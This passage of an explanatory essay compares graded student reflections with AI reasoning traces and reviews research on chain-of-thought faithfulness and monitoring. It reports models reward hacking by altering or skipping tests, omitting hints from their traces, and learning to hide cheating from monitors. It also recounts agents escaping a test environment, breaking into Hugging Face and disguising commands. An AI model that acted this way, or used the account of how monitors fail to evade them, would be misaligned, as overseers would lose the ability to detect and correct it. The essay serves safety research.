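The marks may vary because people reflect well on some events and badly on others, in which case each mark could be accurate about its own essay. Kassab and colleagues found much steadier scores in Qatar, where differences between students accounted for 46.6% of the variation and changes in a student's score from one occasion to the next for only 5.2%. Their students submitted portfolios with several entries, which the university encouraged them to go over with a mentor first. We would expect steady scores from a stable capacity to reflect,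 but also from a stable talent for writing what the rubric rewards.

### Whether the marks predict anything else

To test validity, researchers check whether reflection scores correlate with something that reflection should improve, often communication with patients. Franco and colleagues ran a 25-hour elective communication course at three universities in Brazil and one in Portugal. All 69 students took a multiple-choice knowledge test and a six-station practical examination, in which observers watched them do tasks such as breaking bad news. Writing a reflection was optional, and the results cover the 32 students who wrote one.

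Two researchers scored each reflection for depth, using the REFLECT rubric, and also counted how many themes it covered.

| Score for the reflection | Correlation with practical examination | Correlation with knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 0.250 (p = 0.168) | −0.219 (p = 0.228) |
| Number of themes | 0.412 (p = 0.019) | 0.439 (p = 0.012) |

The depth scores had no significant correlation with either test, although the two researchers agreed well on them (0.816). The cruder count of themes correlated better. Franco and colleagues prefer the explanation that depth of reflection is a separate competence, perhaps linked to a student's values and professional identity, which ordinary examinations do not assess. They also consider that writing may fail to capture how students reflect, that depth scores may partly measure writing skill, and that grading may lead students to "play the game".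 Reflection during a consultation might also matter more to performance than reflection afterwards.

A score that measured only skill with the template could produce the same pattern, so these data can't support the idea of a separate competence, though it may be right. The sample is also too small to rule out a useful correlation, since the 95% interval for depth and practical performance runs from −0.11 to 0.55. *Grading reflective essays* (Makarem, Rahme and colleagues, 2023) has the same problem with trainee family doctors in Beirut. One rater who rescored 104 essays after a month was very consistent (0.819), but the scores correlated −0.412 with performance at a communication station. Given its p-value of 0.162, that correlation must be based on only about 13 doctors, so we can learn almost nothing from it.

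Moniz and colleagues' result is harder to dismiss. In their larger group, reflection scores correlated only 0.13 with a practical clinical examination and 0.10 with multiple-choice tests. Unreliable scores lower such correlations, but correcting for this raises the 0.13 only to about 0.18. Franco and colleagues fairly object that the examination was not designed to test the same competence as the reflections.

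The best evidence on the other side is again from Qatar, where Kassab and colleagues found that portfolio marks that counted towards students' grades correlated 0.47 with communication skills and 0.28 with multiple-choice tests. The marks evidently contained some information about the students, but it could have been about reflection or about diligence and fluency, which would help with a portfolio, a conversation with a patient and a tutor's rating alike. *Reflective writing skills in medical students in Universiti Sains Malaysia* (Mustaffa, 2024) found higher reflection scores among students with better first-year grades. It also found that women scored higher than men, particularly for attending to emotion. The women may have reflected more on their emotions, or they may have been more used to writing about them.

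Even a reliable correlation of zero could mean either that the mark doesn't measure reflection or that reflection doesn't improve how students talk to patients. The second possibility would weaken the case for the whole exercise, and a better rubric wouldn't fix that.

Ross, Bohlmann and Marren (2024), in *Reflective writing as summative assessment in higher education*, reviewed 22 studies and found that students tended to write better reflections when courses gave them more support, such as explicit frameworks and feedback. The support may help students reflect, or it may help them write what the rubric describes. Ross and colleagues warn that an overly prescriptive framework may encourage students to perform reflection.

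### Reflections written by a chatbot

Chatbots let researchers test whether teachers can recognize reflections by a writer that was never on the ward. In *Can educators distinguish between medical student and generative AI‐authored reflections?*, Wraith, Carnegy and colleagues (2025) took four reflections by second-year students at Imperial College London. They gave the opening section of each to a chatbot based on GPT-4 and had it write the other three sections. Then 28 clinicians who taught at the school each read four reflections and said who had written them. Some read only students' work, some read only the chatbot's, and the rest read two of each.

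Across the four topics, the educators were right in 32 of 56 readings of AI-written texts (57%) and 44 of 56 readings of student texts (79%). They averaged 2.7 correct answers out of 4, compared with the 2 expected from guessing. By topic, they correctly identified between 36% and 64% of AI-written texts (sensitivity) and between 64% and 86% of student texts (specificity).

So the texts contained some clues to their origin, but not enough for a teacher to act on. At these rates, if 20 of 100 reflections came from a chatbot, a teacher would catch about 11 and wrongly suspect about 17 students. Wraith and colleagues mention an earlier dental study in which three educators were right 85% of the time, so performance varies. But GPT-4 is now an old model, and the texts in the Imperial study were unedited, so detection has probably become harder.

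Many of the clues also had little to do with reflection. Educators attributed spelling mistakes to students and polished sentences to AI. They considered the content too, taking emotions, unexpected topics and specific aims for improvement as signs of a student. When they mistook the chatbot's writing for a student's, they often thought the student was excellent.

The chatbot had no memory of the patient and no feelings about the event, yet in 24 of 56 readings an experienced teacher attributed its text to a student. Those signs are therefore weak evidence that a student had the thoughts the text describes. Such texts may still contain some evidence of thought, since the educators beat chance. Wraith and colleagues did not ask any students to pretend, so the experiment does not show whether teachers would spot a student who did. A student who submits a chatbot's text may also have reflected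 separately, perhaps by talking to friends.

Chatbots can both write and mark reflections. In *Beyond Red Pen*, a study of reflective assignments by dermatology students, ChatGPT's total marks correlated 0.990 with those of human assessors. The correlation was lower for the parts on clinical reasoning (0.678) and Gibbs's reflective cycle (0.734), and the researchers suspect that ChatGPT favours structured writing that closely follows the rubric. A text can be easy to score and still reveal little about the process that produced it. A low-scoring text can also be informative. If the nursing student wrote only that she had misread the chart and given the tablet two hours late, she would score near the bottom of the REFLECT rubric, but her tutor would know what to teach her next.

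## What a reasoning trace shows before its content is graded

The nursing student writes her reflection after the shift, so nothing in it can change the fact that the tablet was two hours late. A model writes its reasoning trace during the task, and each word can depend on the words before it, so deleting half the trace might change the answer. This gives developers a reason to trust a trace that doesn't apply when tutors read a reflection. But a model can also write text it doesn't need, which is closer to a commentary on the answer than to the working behind it.

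### Explaining a choice and thinking aloud

Psychologists have long disagreed about how far to trust people's reports of their own thinking. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often cannot tell what caused their judgements, although they readily give reasons. One of their best examples is an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for someone holding one to reach the other. When they got stuck, Maier walked past and casually set one cord swinging. They then tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum, typically within 45 seconds.

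Maier then asked where the idea had come from. People gave answers such as "It just dawned on me", and even after persistent questioning just under a third mentioned his hint. Before giving the real hint, he had shown some of them a useless one, twirling a weight on a cord. All of these people said the useless hint had helped and the real one had not.

Nisbett and Wilson found similar errors in their own studies. They asked 52 passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, virtually everyone denied that it had affected their choice. People also named causes that had made no difference. A power saw running outside the room had no detectable effect on how students rated a film, but 55% of those who heard it said that it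 had lowered at least one of their ratings. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it, and that these explanations are right when the real cause is also plausible.

Even a sincere reflection can be wrong. A nursing student might write that she misread a chart because she was tired, when its layout would have misled her even if she had been rested. Tiredness is the more obvious explanation, and her tutor would probably accept it.

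Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that these studies have limits. Some people may have denied an influence because they didn't want to look foolish. The researchers also asked their questions seconds or minutes after the event, so the results do not rule out that people could report accurately on a thought while having it.

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) distinguished reports given during a task from reports given afterwards, and thinking aloud from explaining. A person who thinks aloud says whatever is already in their attention, putting images into words if necessary. Ericsson and Simon predicted that this would leave the thinking unchanged. A person who has to give reasons, or to report only certain kinds of thought, must attend to things they would otherwise have ignored, and this can change how they do the task. Ericsson and Simon attributed the mistakes that Nisbett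 and Wilson had collected to questions about information that people had never attended to, and so had to infer because they could not remember it.

Ericsson and Simon did not think researchers should take every report at face value. If someone solves a problem and then says yes when asked whether they used subgoals, the answer is weak evidence, because they could easily have said yes without consulting any memory of the solution. If they immediately describe particular subgoals that fit the problem and the other evidence of how they solved it, the report is much harder to explain unless they used those subgoals. The same test is useful for a model's trace, where a reader can learn a lot from a calculation that leads to the answer but little from a general remark about having checked it carefully.

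Fox, Ericsson and Best tested the prediction about thinking aloud in a 2011 meta-analysis, *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* It combined 94 comparisons of people who spoke during a task with people who did it silently, covering nearly 3,500 participants. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance (r = −0.03, not significantly different from zero), but people who had to describe or explain their thoughts performed better than the silent groups. Both kinds of speaking tended to lengthen the tasks.

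The result for explaining gives some support to teachers who assign reflections, since having to give reasons can improve thinking. But that change also makes the explanation a poorer record of how the person would have thought without the assignment. Both effects can occur before anyone grades the work. The result for thinking aloud shows only that speaking does not disturb the task, so the speech may still leave out important thoughts.

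A trace is more like thinking aloud than like a reflection, but it differs from thinking aloud in one respect. The people in these experiments could think silently, so speaking hardly affected their performance, whereas a reasoning model often does much worse without its trace. On a hard problem, the trace is more like the working for a long multiplication, which most people can't finish without paper. The working includes the carried digits because the person needed to write them down. For 3 × 4, a person might still write some working, but they wouldn't need it to get the answer.

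### Planted hints

Researchers can test a model much as Maier tested people, by planting a hint and checking whether the model mentions it in its trace. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. If a model switched to the hinted answer when the hint was present, they inferred that the hint had influenced it and checked whether the model acknowledged this in its trace. They used six kinds of hint, including a statement that a Stanford professor favoured an answer. Others put the answer in the question's metadata, in code for grading the question, or in a message saying that the model had gained unauthorized access to it.

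On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. For the two kinds of hint that involved something improper, the grading code and the unauthorized access, the rates fell to 20% for Claude and 29% for R1. Traces that omitted the hint were longer on average than traces that mentioned it, so the omissions were not due to brevity. DeepSeek had scored R1's traces for harmlessness and language, so R1 is not a pure example of an ungraded model.

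Chen and colleagues then studied reward hacking by training a model in six settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer and the grader rewarded that answer. The model learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six settings it mentioned the hint in less than 2% of its traces, even though nobody had penalised it for mentioning the hint. A developer reading those traces would have missed nearly all the cheating.

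How often a model mentions a hint depends heavily on the hint. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a hint 59% of the time, compared with 7% for the DeepSeek model without reasoning training. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that Chua and Evans used only hints in which somebody suggests an answer. It also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers of 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A faithfulness rate such as 39% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what was in the prompt.

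Some apparent omissions may also be lucky guesses. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 hard multiple-choice questions without any hints. The model got 52 wrong the first time and got 16 of those right the second time. If the second run had included hints, a researcher might have credited them with all 16. Chen and colleagues corrected for random guessing, but METR points out that a model that has ruled out one or two options will guess right more often than the correction assumes.

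*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to treating every unmentioned hint as unfaithfulness, because that method assumes a model's internal computation can be read out neatly as a step-by-step story. This is a fair objection to calling such traces false. A person who takes a colleague's advice and then works through the problem might give an honest account of the working without mentioning the colleague. But a trace that omits the grading code doesn't help a monitor find out whether the model used it, even if the omission doesn't make the trace false.

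The omissions also occur without artificial hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmarks with nothing planted in the prompt. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and supports it with a different argument each time. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

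### Reasoning that the model has to write

Most of these hints reveal the answer, so a model can go from "the professor thinks it's A" to "A" without writing anything, as a person can go from 3 × 4 to 12. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that traces omit the hints for this reason. They distinguished a trace that rationalises an answer from a trace that computes it. When they repeated earlier experiments with versions of the bad behaviour hard enough to require written reasoning, the reasoning appeared in the trace and a monitor could find it.

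METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tested this on a larger scale. METR replaced the multiple-choice questions with difficult mathematics problems whose answers are whole numbers, which makes guessing impractical. It kept only problems that a model had failed all ten times, so a right answer meant the model had almost certainly used the clue. It then wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One clue, a note about a software update, gave the expected answer as the number of characters in a line of Latin plus 4,002.

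To find out which clues needed written reasoning, METR asked each model to decode them without writing any. METR classed a clue as requiring a trace if the model gave the right number at most 1% of the time, and as trivial if the model was right at least 99% of the time. The three clues that METR had copied from Anthropic's earlier tests were trivial for every model.

METR judged the traces by two standards. The strict standard required the model to acknowledge in its trace that it used a clue. The relaxed standard required only that the trace show every major step from the clue to the answer. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and the model attributes these numbers to a dream, multiplies 8 by 2, adds 7 and answers 23. Its trace meets the relaxed standard because a reader can follow the calculation, but fails the strict one because the model gives a false account of where the numbers came from.

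The traces were unreliable by the strict standard, even for complicated clues, but almost perfect by the relaxed standard when the clue required written reasoning. In 21,272 such runs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B, METR found three in which the trace plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. Even in those three, the model might have solved the problem honestly.

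A monitor would not normally be told about a clue. METR therefore gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the clue, and asked it whether the solver had used one. Across all clues, o3 correctly flagged 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue and cleared 96.2% of those that had not. It still flagged about 99% of the runs with clues simple enough to use without a trace, although these traces often did not mention the clue. The monitor could detect that the written mathematics did not lead to the answer. This result is a strong argument for treating faithfulness and monitorability as separate properties.

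METR's design also makes the monitor's task easier here. All the runs with clues used problems that the model couldn't solve, while all the runs without clues used problems it had solved at least once. A trace of failed attempts followed by a correct answer is suspicious, but a model cheating outside the experiment might take a shortcut on a problem it could have solved. METR also had to instruct the models to use the clues, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. A model that is told to use a clue may mention it more readily than one that uses it unprompted.

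Even error rates this low can be a problem when misbehaviour is rare. If 100 runs in 100,000 involve cheating, a monitor with METR's rates would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 3,800 honest runs, so about one flag in 39 would be correct. That may be acceptable if a second check takes little effort, but a developer could not treat each flag as proof of cheating.

### When necessary reasoning still omits the cause

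Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that Emmons and colleagues' distinction does not hold everywhere, so a developer cannot trust a trace just because the task needs one. They tested models of up to 31 billion parameters on difficult classification tasks, including the diagnosis of ten thyroid conditions from 22 facts about a patient. They concentrated on cases that the model had less than a 1% chance of getting right without a trace, so the trace could not be a rationalisation of an answer that the model already had.

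They then removed one fact at a time from the prompt and measured how often the model still reached the right diagnosis. Suppose that it is right in 50% of attempts when the prompt states the patient's sex and in 40% when it doesn't. The difference of 10 points is a fifth of the right answers, so the patient's sex must have influenced at least a fifth of them:

minimum share influenced = (0.50 − 0.40) / 0.50 = 0.20

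If only 1% of the traces with right answers use the patient's sex in their reasoning, they omit it in at least 95% of the cases where it mattered.

In the real results for Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24%. The reasoning in the traces almost never used either fact. Bürger and colleagues did not count a fact as used if the trace only repeated it with the patient's other details at the start, since models often repeat these details without using them later.

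Nisbett and Wilson had done nearly the same subtraction with people. Students who had memorised the word pair "ocean-moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Eight such cues raised the average frequency of the target answers from 10% to 20%, so about half of the target answers from cued students must have been due to the cues. The students could recall nearly all the word pairs, but they almost never gave one as a reason for their answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

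A model may need its trace and still omit something that changed the answer, possibly because it needs the trace for other work. For example, it might have to convert the laboratory values into familiar units in writing, then take account of the patient's sex in a single step at the end. To test this, Bürger and colleagues took traces written without the fact and inserted it at the point where the model had settled on an answer, leaving the preceding trace unchanged. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for the patient's sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Most of the influence must therefore have worked by altering what the model wrote along the way, much as the position of the stockings affected people's judgements of quality without becoming one of their reasons.

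Bürger and colleagues suggest that a trace will reveal a factor if the model must spend many consecutive steps mainly on that factor. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits METR's results, because a model can't count the characters in a line of Latin by being slightly biased towards the right number. METR had also predicted that traces would be unreliable about simple influences, such as whether a model took an applicant's sex or race into account when reviewing a CV.

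The experiment is limited because sex is a legitimate consideration in diagnosis, so these models were not hiding anything improper. Bürger and colleagues also had to assume that a fact with a noticeable effect on the answers is important enough to belong in the trace. But the result rules out the simplest version of the necessity argument. Developers need to ask whether the misbehaviour, not only the task, requires written reasoning. A plan to sabotage a large piece of software over several hours probably does, while a slight preference for answers that please the user probably doesn't.

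### A score for monitorability

To tell whether traces are becoming more or less useful, a developer needs a measurement that works across many kinds of behaviour. OpenAI's paper *Monitoring Monitorability* sets one out. The accompanying announcement, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), describes 13 evaluations of three types.

Intervention tests change something in the prompt or surroundings, as in the hint experiments, and check whether a monitor can tell that the change affected the model's behaviour. Process tests use problems with only a few possible solutions. For example, if experts have listed every theorem that could solve a mathematics problem, the monitor has to identify which one the model used. Outcome-property tests check whether the monitor detects behaviour that the researchers can verify independently, such as cheating on a coding task.

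OpenAI scores the monitor by multiplying two rates. The true positive rate is the share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. Suppose that a model cheats in 100 runs and works honestly in 100 others. A monitor that flags 90 of the cheating runs and clears 80 of the honest ones scores

0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

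Multiplying the rates prevents a monitor from scoring well by always giving the same verdict. If only 1% of runs involve cheating, a monitor that never flags anything is right 99% of the time, but it scores 0 because its true positive rate is 0. A monitor that flags everything also scores 0, and one that flags half of runs at random scores 0.25. METR's rates give a score of about 0.96.

The score does not distinguish missed cheating from false alarms. A monitor that catches 80% of cheating runs and clears 90% of honest ones also gets 0.72, although it misses twice as many cheating runs as the monitor in the example. A developer trying to stop a dangerous action would prefer the example monitor, but one with too few staff to investigate false alarms might prefer the other.

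It can also be hard to establish which cases are true negatives. In a hint experiment, a model that doesn't switch to the hinted answer may still have been influenced by the hint in some other way. Bürger and colleagues therefore left the true negative rate out of their score. They acknowledge that a model could then get a perfect score by listing every fact in the prompt as an influence. Such a trace would be useless to a monitor, much as a reflection in which a student confesses to every possible fault would be useless to a tutor.

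OpenAI found that monitoring the trace was substantially more effective than monitoring only the actions and final outputs in almost every setting. This makes sense for a task such as the skipped tests, where a strange function in the code could be a mistake, but the plan to skip every check shows that it isn't. The monitor's score also improved faster with more reasoning time when it could read the trace. Models that wrote longer traces were generally easier to monitor.

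At the end of 2025, OpenAI judged most leading reasoning models to be fairly monitorable, although the AI Security Institute's tests in 2026 pointed to a decline. The tests may be easier than real monitoring, since each checks for a single property that the researchers chose in advance. A model may also behave differently if it recognizes a test.

The models did very badly on one task, Scruples, which tests whether a monitor can detect sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. In each Scruples story, a narrator describes a dispute, and the model has to decide whether the narrator was in the wrong. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) suggest a possible explanation in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. They ran a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 100 stories in which readers strongly agreed that the narrator was in the wrong. The model took the narrator's side 37% of the time without a cue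 and 95% of the time with a cue suggesting that the narrator had done nothing wrong.

Du and colleagues then looked in each trace for any step that made the final answer noticeably more or less likely. They found at least one in 58% of the traces without the cue, but in only 15% of those with it. The cue had mostly determined the answer before the reasoning began, so the model had little need to mention the cue. OpenAI's models are much larger and may work differently, but a monitor would face the same difficulty with any model that agrees with the user from the start.

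### Which steps change the answer

In their main experiment, Du and colleagues tested whether a reader can tell from the text which steps of a trace matter. To measure a step's importance, they had the model complete the solution 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after it, and counted how often it reached its original final answer in each case. The difference between the two rates is the step's "advantage". DeepSeek's training uses a related advantage, but gives it to a whole attempt.

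One trace for a competition geometry problem contains two similar remarks that both look like sensible checks. In one, the model says there may be an error in the problem setup and decides to check again. In the other, it suspects an error in the coordinates of point A. The general remark had no effect on the chance of reaching the final answer, while the one about point A uncovered a sign error and raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%.

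Few reasoning steps have a real effect on the final answer. Du and colleagues called a step consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it had changed the chance of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. About 2% of steps met this standard in mathematics solutions that Qwen3-1.7B wrote with its long reasoning mode off, and the share was even lower with it on.

Du and colleagues asked four language models to find these steps by reading the text. The larger models did better than chance, but even the best scored only about a ninth of what was achievable given the noise in the measurements. They then trained all four models for the task, and the trained models' performance depended on whether the solution had ended in a right or wrong answer.

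| Solutions ending in | Score of trained models | Score achievable given the noise | Steps in their top 0.5% that were consequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer | 0.28–0.30 | about 0.6 | 55–60% |
| A right answer | 0.065–0.10 | 0.51–0.64 | 8–16% |

The scores measure how well each model ranked the steps, and random ranking would score about 0.02. Du and colleagues suspect that wrong answers are partly an easier case because the model often invents the answer in its last step, which is easy to spot. The moments when a model discovers how to solve a problem are harder to recognize.

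*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different method. The study removed steps from traces to find which ones the answer needed. A probe, a simple program that reads a model's internal activity, could identify the important steps even before the model had written the steps that followed. A language model that read only the text could not do so accurately, so much of the information about which steps matter is inside the model but missing from the text.

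A step can have no advantage and still be part of the logic. If a model would solve a problem correctly from any point, no single step changes its chance of success, but the solution still has to contain the right intermediate results. Monitoring doesn't usually require identifying the sentence that had the greatest effect. If a trace contains a plan to skip every test and the model then does so, it hardly matters whether that sentence or an earlier one made the decision inevitable.

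The findings are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to grade the steps. A grader that rewards signs of careful checking would reward both remarks in the geometry solution equally, although only one helped. Reflection rubrics have the same weakness, since in both cases a reader can recognize the form of good thinking much more easily than its effect.

### How much a clean trace is worth

Korbak and colleagues warned that a reasoning trace with no sign of misbehavior is weak evidence of safety if the model could have misbehaved without writing anything down.

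Suppose a model cheats in 10% of its runs and the monitor never flags an honest run. If cheating requires written reasoning and the monitor catches 99% of it, about 0.1% of unflagged runs involve cheating. If the model can cheat without written reasoning, and its traces mention the cheating only as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces acknowledged hints, the monitor catches 25% of it, and 7.7% of unflagged runs involve cheating. That is only slightly below the original 10%.

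An ungraded trace is therefore useful but incomplete evidence, already less reliable about simple influences than about complicated plans, even if no developer has given the model a reason to leave anything out. If a developer starts to penalise the plans that appear in the trace, the 99% in the favourable case may fall too.

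## Training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning

When OpenAI lowered the reward for every attempt whose trace revealed a plan to cheat, the model solved more tasks honestly. With further training, it still cheated fairly often, but the monitor that read its traces caught almost none of it. Reinforcement learning can produce this result even if the model does not aim to deceive anyone.

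### How the penalty changes the model

Suppose a coding model makes 16 attempts at one task. Three solve it honestly, six cheat and state the plan in their traces, one cheats without mentioning it, and six fail. A grader that checks only the test results gives 1 to the first ten attempts and 0 to the failures. The developer then adds a monitor, so that an attempt earns 1 only if it passes the tests and the monitor does not flag its trace. Assume that the monitor flags all six stated plans and nothing else. DeepSeek's formula gives these advantages:

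| Attempts | Number | Advantage without the monitor | Advantage with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the task honestly | 3 | +0.77 | +1.73 |
| Cheat and state the plan | 6 | +0.77 | −0.58 |
| Cheat without stating the plan | 1 | +0.77 | +1.73 |
| Fail | 6 | −1.29 | −0.58 |

With the monitor in place, each update makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the four that were rewarded. The reward reflects only that all four passed the tests without stating a plan to cheat, so it doesn't distinguish the three honest solutions from the one silent cheat. Most of the pressure is still towards honesty, and the developer would see a real improvement.

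The same penalty does more harm on a task that the model can't solve honestly, because the model has no honest success to learn from. If only one of 16 attempts earns a reward, and that attempt cheats silently, it gets an advantage of +3.87 and the other 15 get −0.26. The model uses the same network for every task, so a habit it learns on hard tasks may carry over to easier ones.

Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, treats such a penalty as a form of natural selection. In Hochberg's mathematical model, silent cheating can start out rare and still overtake open cheating on tasks with no honest solution. The time this takes is

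*t* = ln(open / silent) / [*sq*(*d*₁ − *d*₂ − *c*)]

"Open" and "silent" are the frequencies of the two kinds of cheating when the penalty begins, *s* is the learning rate, and *q* is the share of tasks with no honest solution. The monitor detects open cheating with probability *d*₁ and silent cheating with probability *d*₂, and *c* is the reward lost by concealing the cheating. The formula applies only if *d*₁ − *d*₂ exceeds *c*, since otherwise concealment does not increase the reward.

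If the denominator is 0.1 and open cheats initially outnumber silent ones by 99 to 1, silent cheating becomes more common than open cheating after about 46 units of training time. At 999 to 1, it takes about 69 units. Making silent cheating ten times rarer at the start therefore lengthens the delay by only about half, and during that delay the penalty appears to be working.

Hochberg's example of digital organisms, programs that copy themselves, shows that this process requires little of what is being selected. The researcher Ofria tested organisms in a separate environment and eliminated any that replicated faster than their parents. The population evolved to pause replication during the test. An important difference is that training a language model moves its behaviour toward higher reward, whereas mutations arise whether or not they help. A penalty in training can therefore create evasive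 behaviour as well as spread it.

Baum (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* by comparing incentives. Training can favour breaking a safety rule if doing so earns more reward on average than respecting it, even after penalties for the violations a monitor detects. More training can then make the model less safe by making it better at evading the monitor.

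### What the writer knows about the reader

The coding model can learn from rewards alone to leave the plan out, so unlike the nursing student, it does not need to know that anyone will read its work. Students can learn from marks in a similar way. The medical student who began inventing reflections after a true one failed had learned from the marks as well as from the stated criteria.

Models, like students, can also respond to what they know about a reader. Haskins, Chughtai and Engels trained models on documents stating that their reasoning was monitored, then gave them a task involving deception. The rate of undetected deception rose from 1.7% to 25.7% for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The effect was weaker on a harder task, where the models relied more on their written reasoning.

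A case from July 2026 looks even more like the student's. During an OpenAI test on a hacking benchmark, agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hochberg recounts that the agents wrongly expected the benchmark's scorer to audit their transcripts, and that they disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts investigators examined. But they discussed this tampering openly in their reasoning traces. Hochberg points out that the incident does not show that training against a monitor had taught them to conceal anything. In the METR post *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) finds that current models are still relatively bad at concealment, citing the large amount of evidence that recent incidents left in traces and logs.

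### Detection with and without the trace

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues) is OpenAI's full account of its 2025 work and covers two studies with different models. The first is the training run in which GPT-4o monitored a more advanced model without affecting its reward. The more advanced model discovered two cheats that worked in nearly every coding task. One ended the test run before all the tests had finished, and the other skipped tests. Once the researchers knew about these cheats, they could find both with a simple text search and compare the results with the monitor's verdicts.

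They gave one copy of the monitor the model's actions and final outputs, and gave another copy the reasoning trace as well.

| What the monitor read | Caught, early exit | Caught, skipped tests | Caught, both cheats | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | about 81% |
| Actions, outputs and trace | 93% | 97% | 95% | about 77% |

The monitor missed 40% of the cheating when it couldn't read the reasoning trace and 5% when it could. The last column understates the monitor's accuracy because the monitor was looking for any misbehaviour, but the researchers counted a flag as correct only if it matched one of the two known cheats.

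GPT-4o was much weaker at programming than the model it monitored, so a developer may be able to use a weaker, trusted model to oversee a stronger one. It also caught cheats that worked only on particular tasks, such as writing placeholder code where the tests were thin and recovering reference solutions from files that someone had forgotten to delete. However, the 95% figure applies only to the two widespread cheats, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that there may have been other cheats that both the monitor and the staff missed.

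### Putting the monitor in the reward

In the second study, Baker and colleagues trained a less advanced model in the same kind of coding environment. Each task was a small codebase in which some tests failed, and the model earned a reward for making them all pass. The researchers told it not to change the tests but left it able to. Afterwards, they restored the original tests and ran them. They counted an attempt as cheating if the code passed the altered tests but failed the original ones. This method misses other cheats, such as code that simply returns the expected answers, but on inspection they found that altering the tests was the cheat the model learned most easily.

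The researchers compared a baseline model, which only had to pass the tests, with one that also had to avoid triggering the monitor. This time, GPT-4o read both models' traces but not their actions, because the researchers wanted to isolate the effect on the trace.

The baseline model cheated increasingly often during training, and its reasoning showed it openly. Halfway through training, the monitor caught almost every case. The trace with the plan to skip every test came from this model. The penalised model produced more honest solutions than the baseline throughout training and cheated less overall. But it still cheated "at a fairly high rate", and the share of its cheating that the monitor caught fell to nearly zero.

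In an example OpenAI published from the penalised model, most of the trace reads like ordinary debugging. The model considers why a test is failing, decides that one function wrongly increases a counter, and plans to fix the function, though the last line also mentions adapting the test instead. The model then replaces the check in the test with a statement that does nothing. The last line might make a reader suspicious, but the trace gives no clear warning of this.

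This could mislead a developer. Suppose that the baseline model cheats in 600 of 1,000 attempts and the monitor flags 590 of them. The penalised model cheats in 400, and the monitor flags 10. Flags have fallen by 98%, although cheating has fallen by only a third. A developer who can't check the attempts independently sees only the fall in flags.

Baker and colleagues also considered a fairer comparison, in which both models benefit from the monitor. Instead of training against the monitor, a developer can use it afterwards as a filter, sampling solutions (up to 32 per task in this comparison) until one passes. Early in training, the penalised model still solved more tasks honestly than the filtered baseline and cheated no more often, so a little training against the monitor was a real improvement.

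About a quarter of the way through training, the penalised model's cheating began to rise quickly, while the filtered baseline's stayed low. By the middle of training, the baseline often could not produce any solution the monitor would accept. That makes it less useful, but the developer at least knows it has failed. The penalised model could always produce a solution that passed the monitor, whether or not it had cheated.

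These results suggest stopping training early, before concealment spreads. Baker and colleagues agree that this would work if developers had a measure of cheating that was valid for all their tasks. The researchers had one here because they had built the weakness into the tasks. In ordinary training, a developer with such a measure could directly withhold reward for cheating and would have much less need to grade the trace.

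OpenAI therefore advised developers not to put strong optimization pressure on reasoning traces, and to be extremely cautious even with light pressure. A developer who follows this advice might have to release a slightly less capable model, or one that is more expensive to run, to keep its traces informative. Baker and colleagues call this tradeoff a "monitorability tax".

The experiment made cheating easier to conceal because the monitor could not see the model's actions. Such crude cheating would otherwise have been detected, and a more complicated cheat might require a written plan that the monitor could read. The study still shows that a penalty on traces can remove the warning signs faster than the cheating, on tasks that OpenAI also used to train its leading models. It doesn't show how often this would happen with other tasks and monitors.

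### Open models and their internal activity

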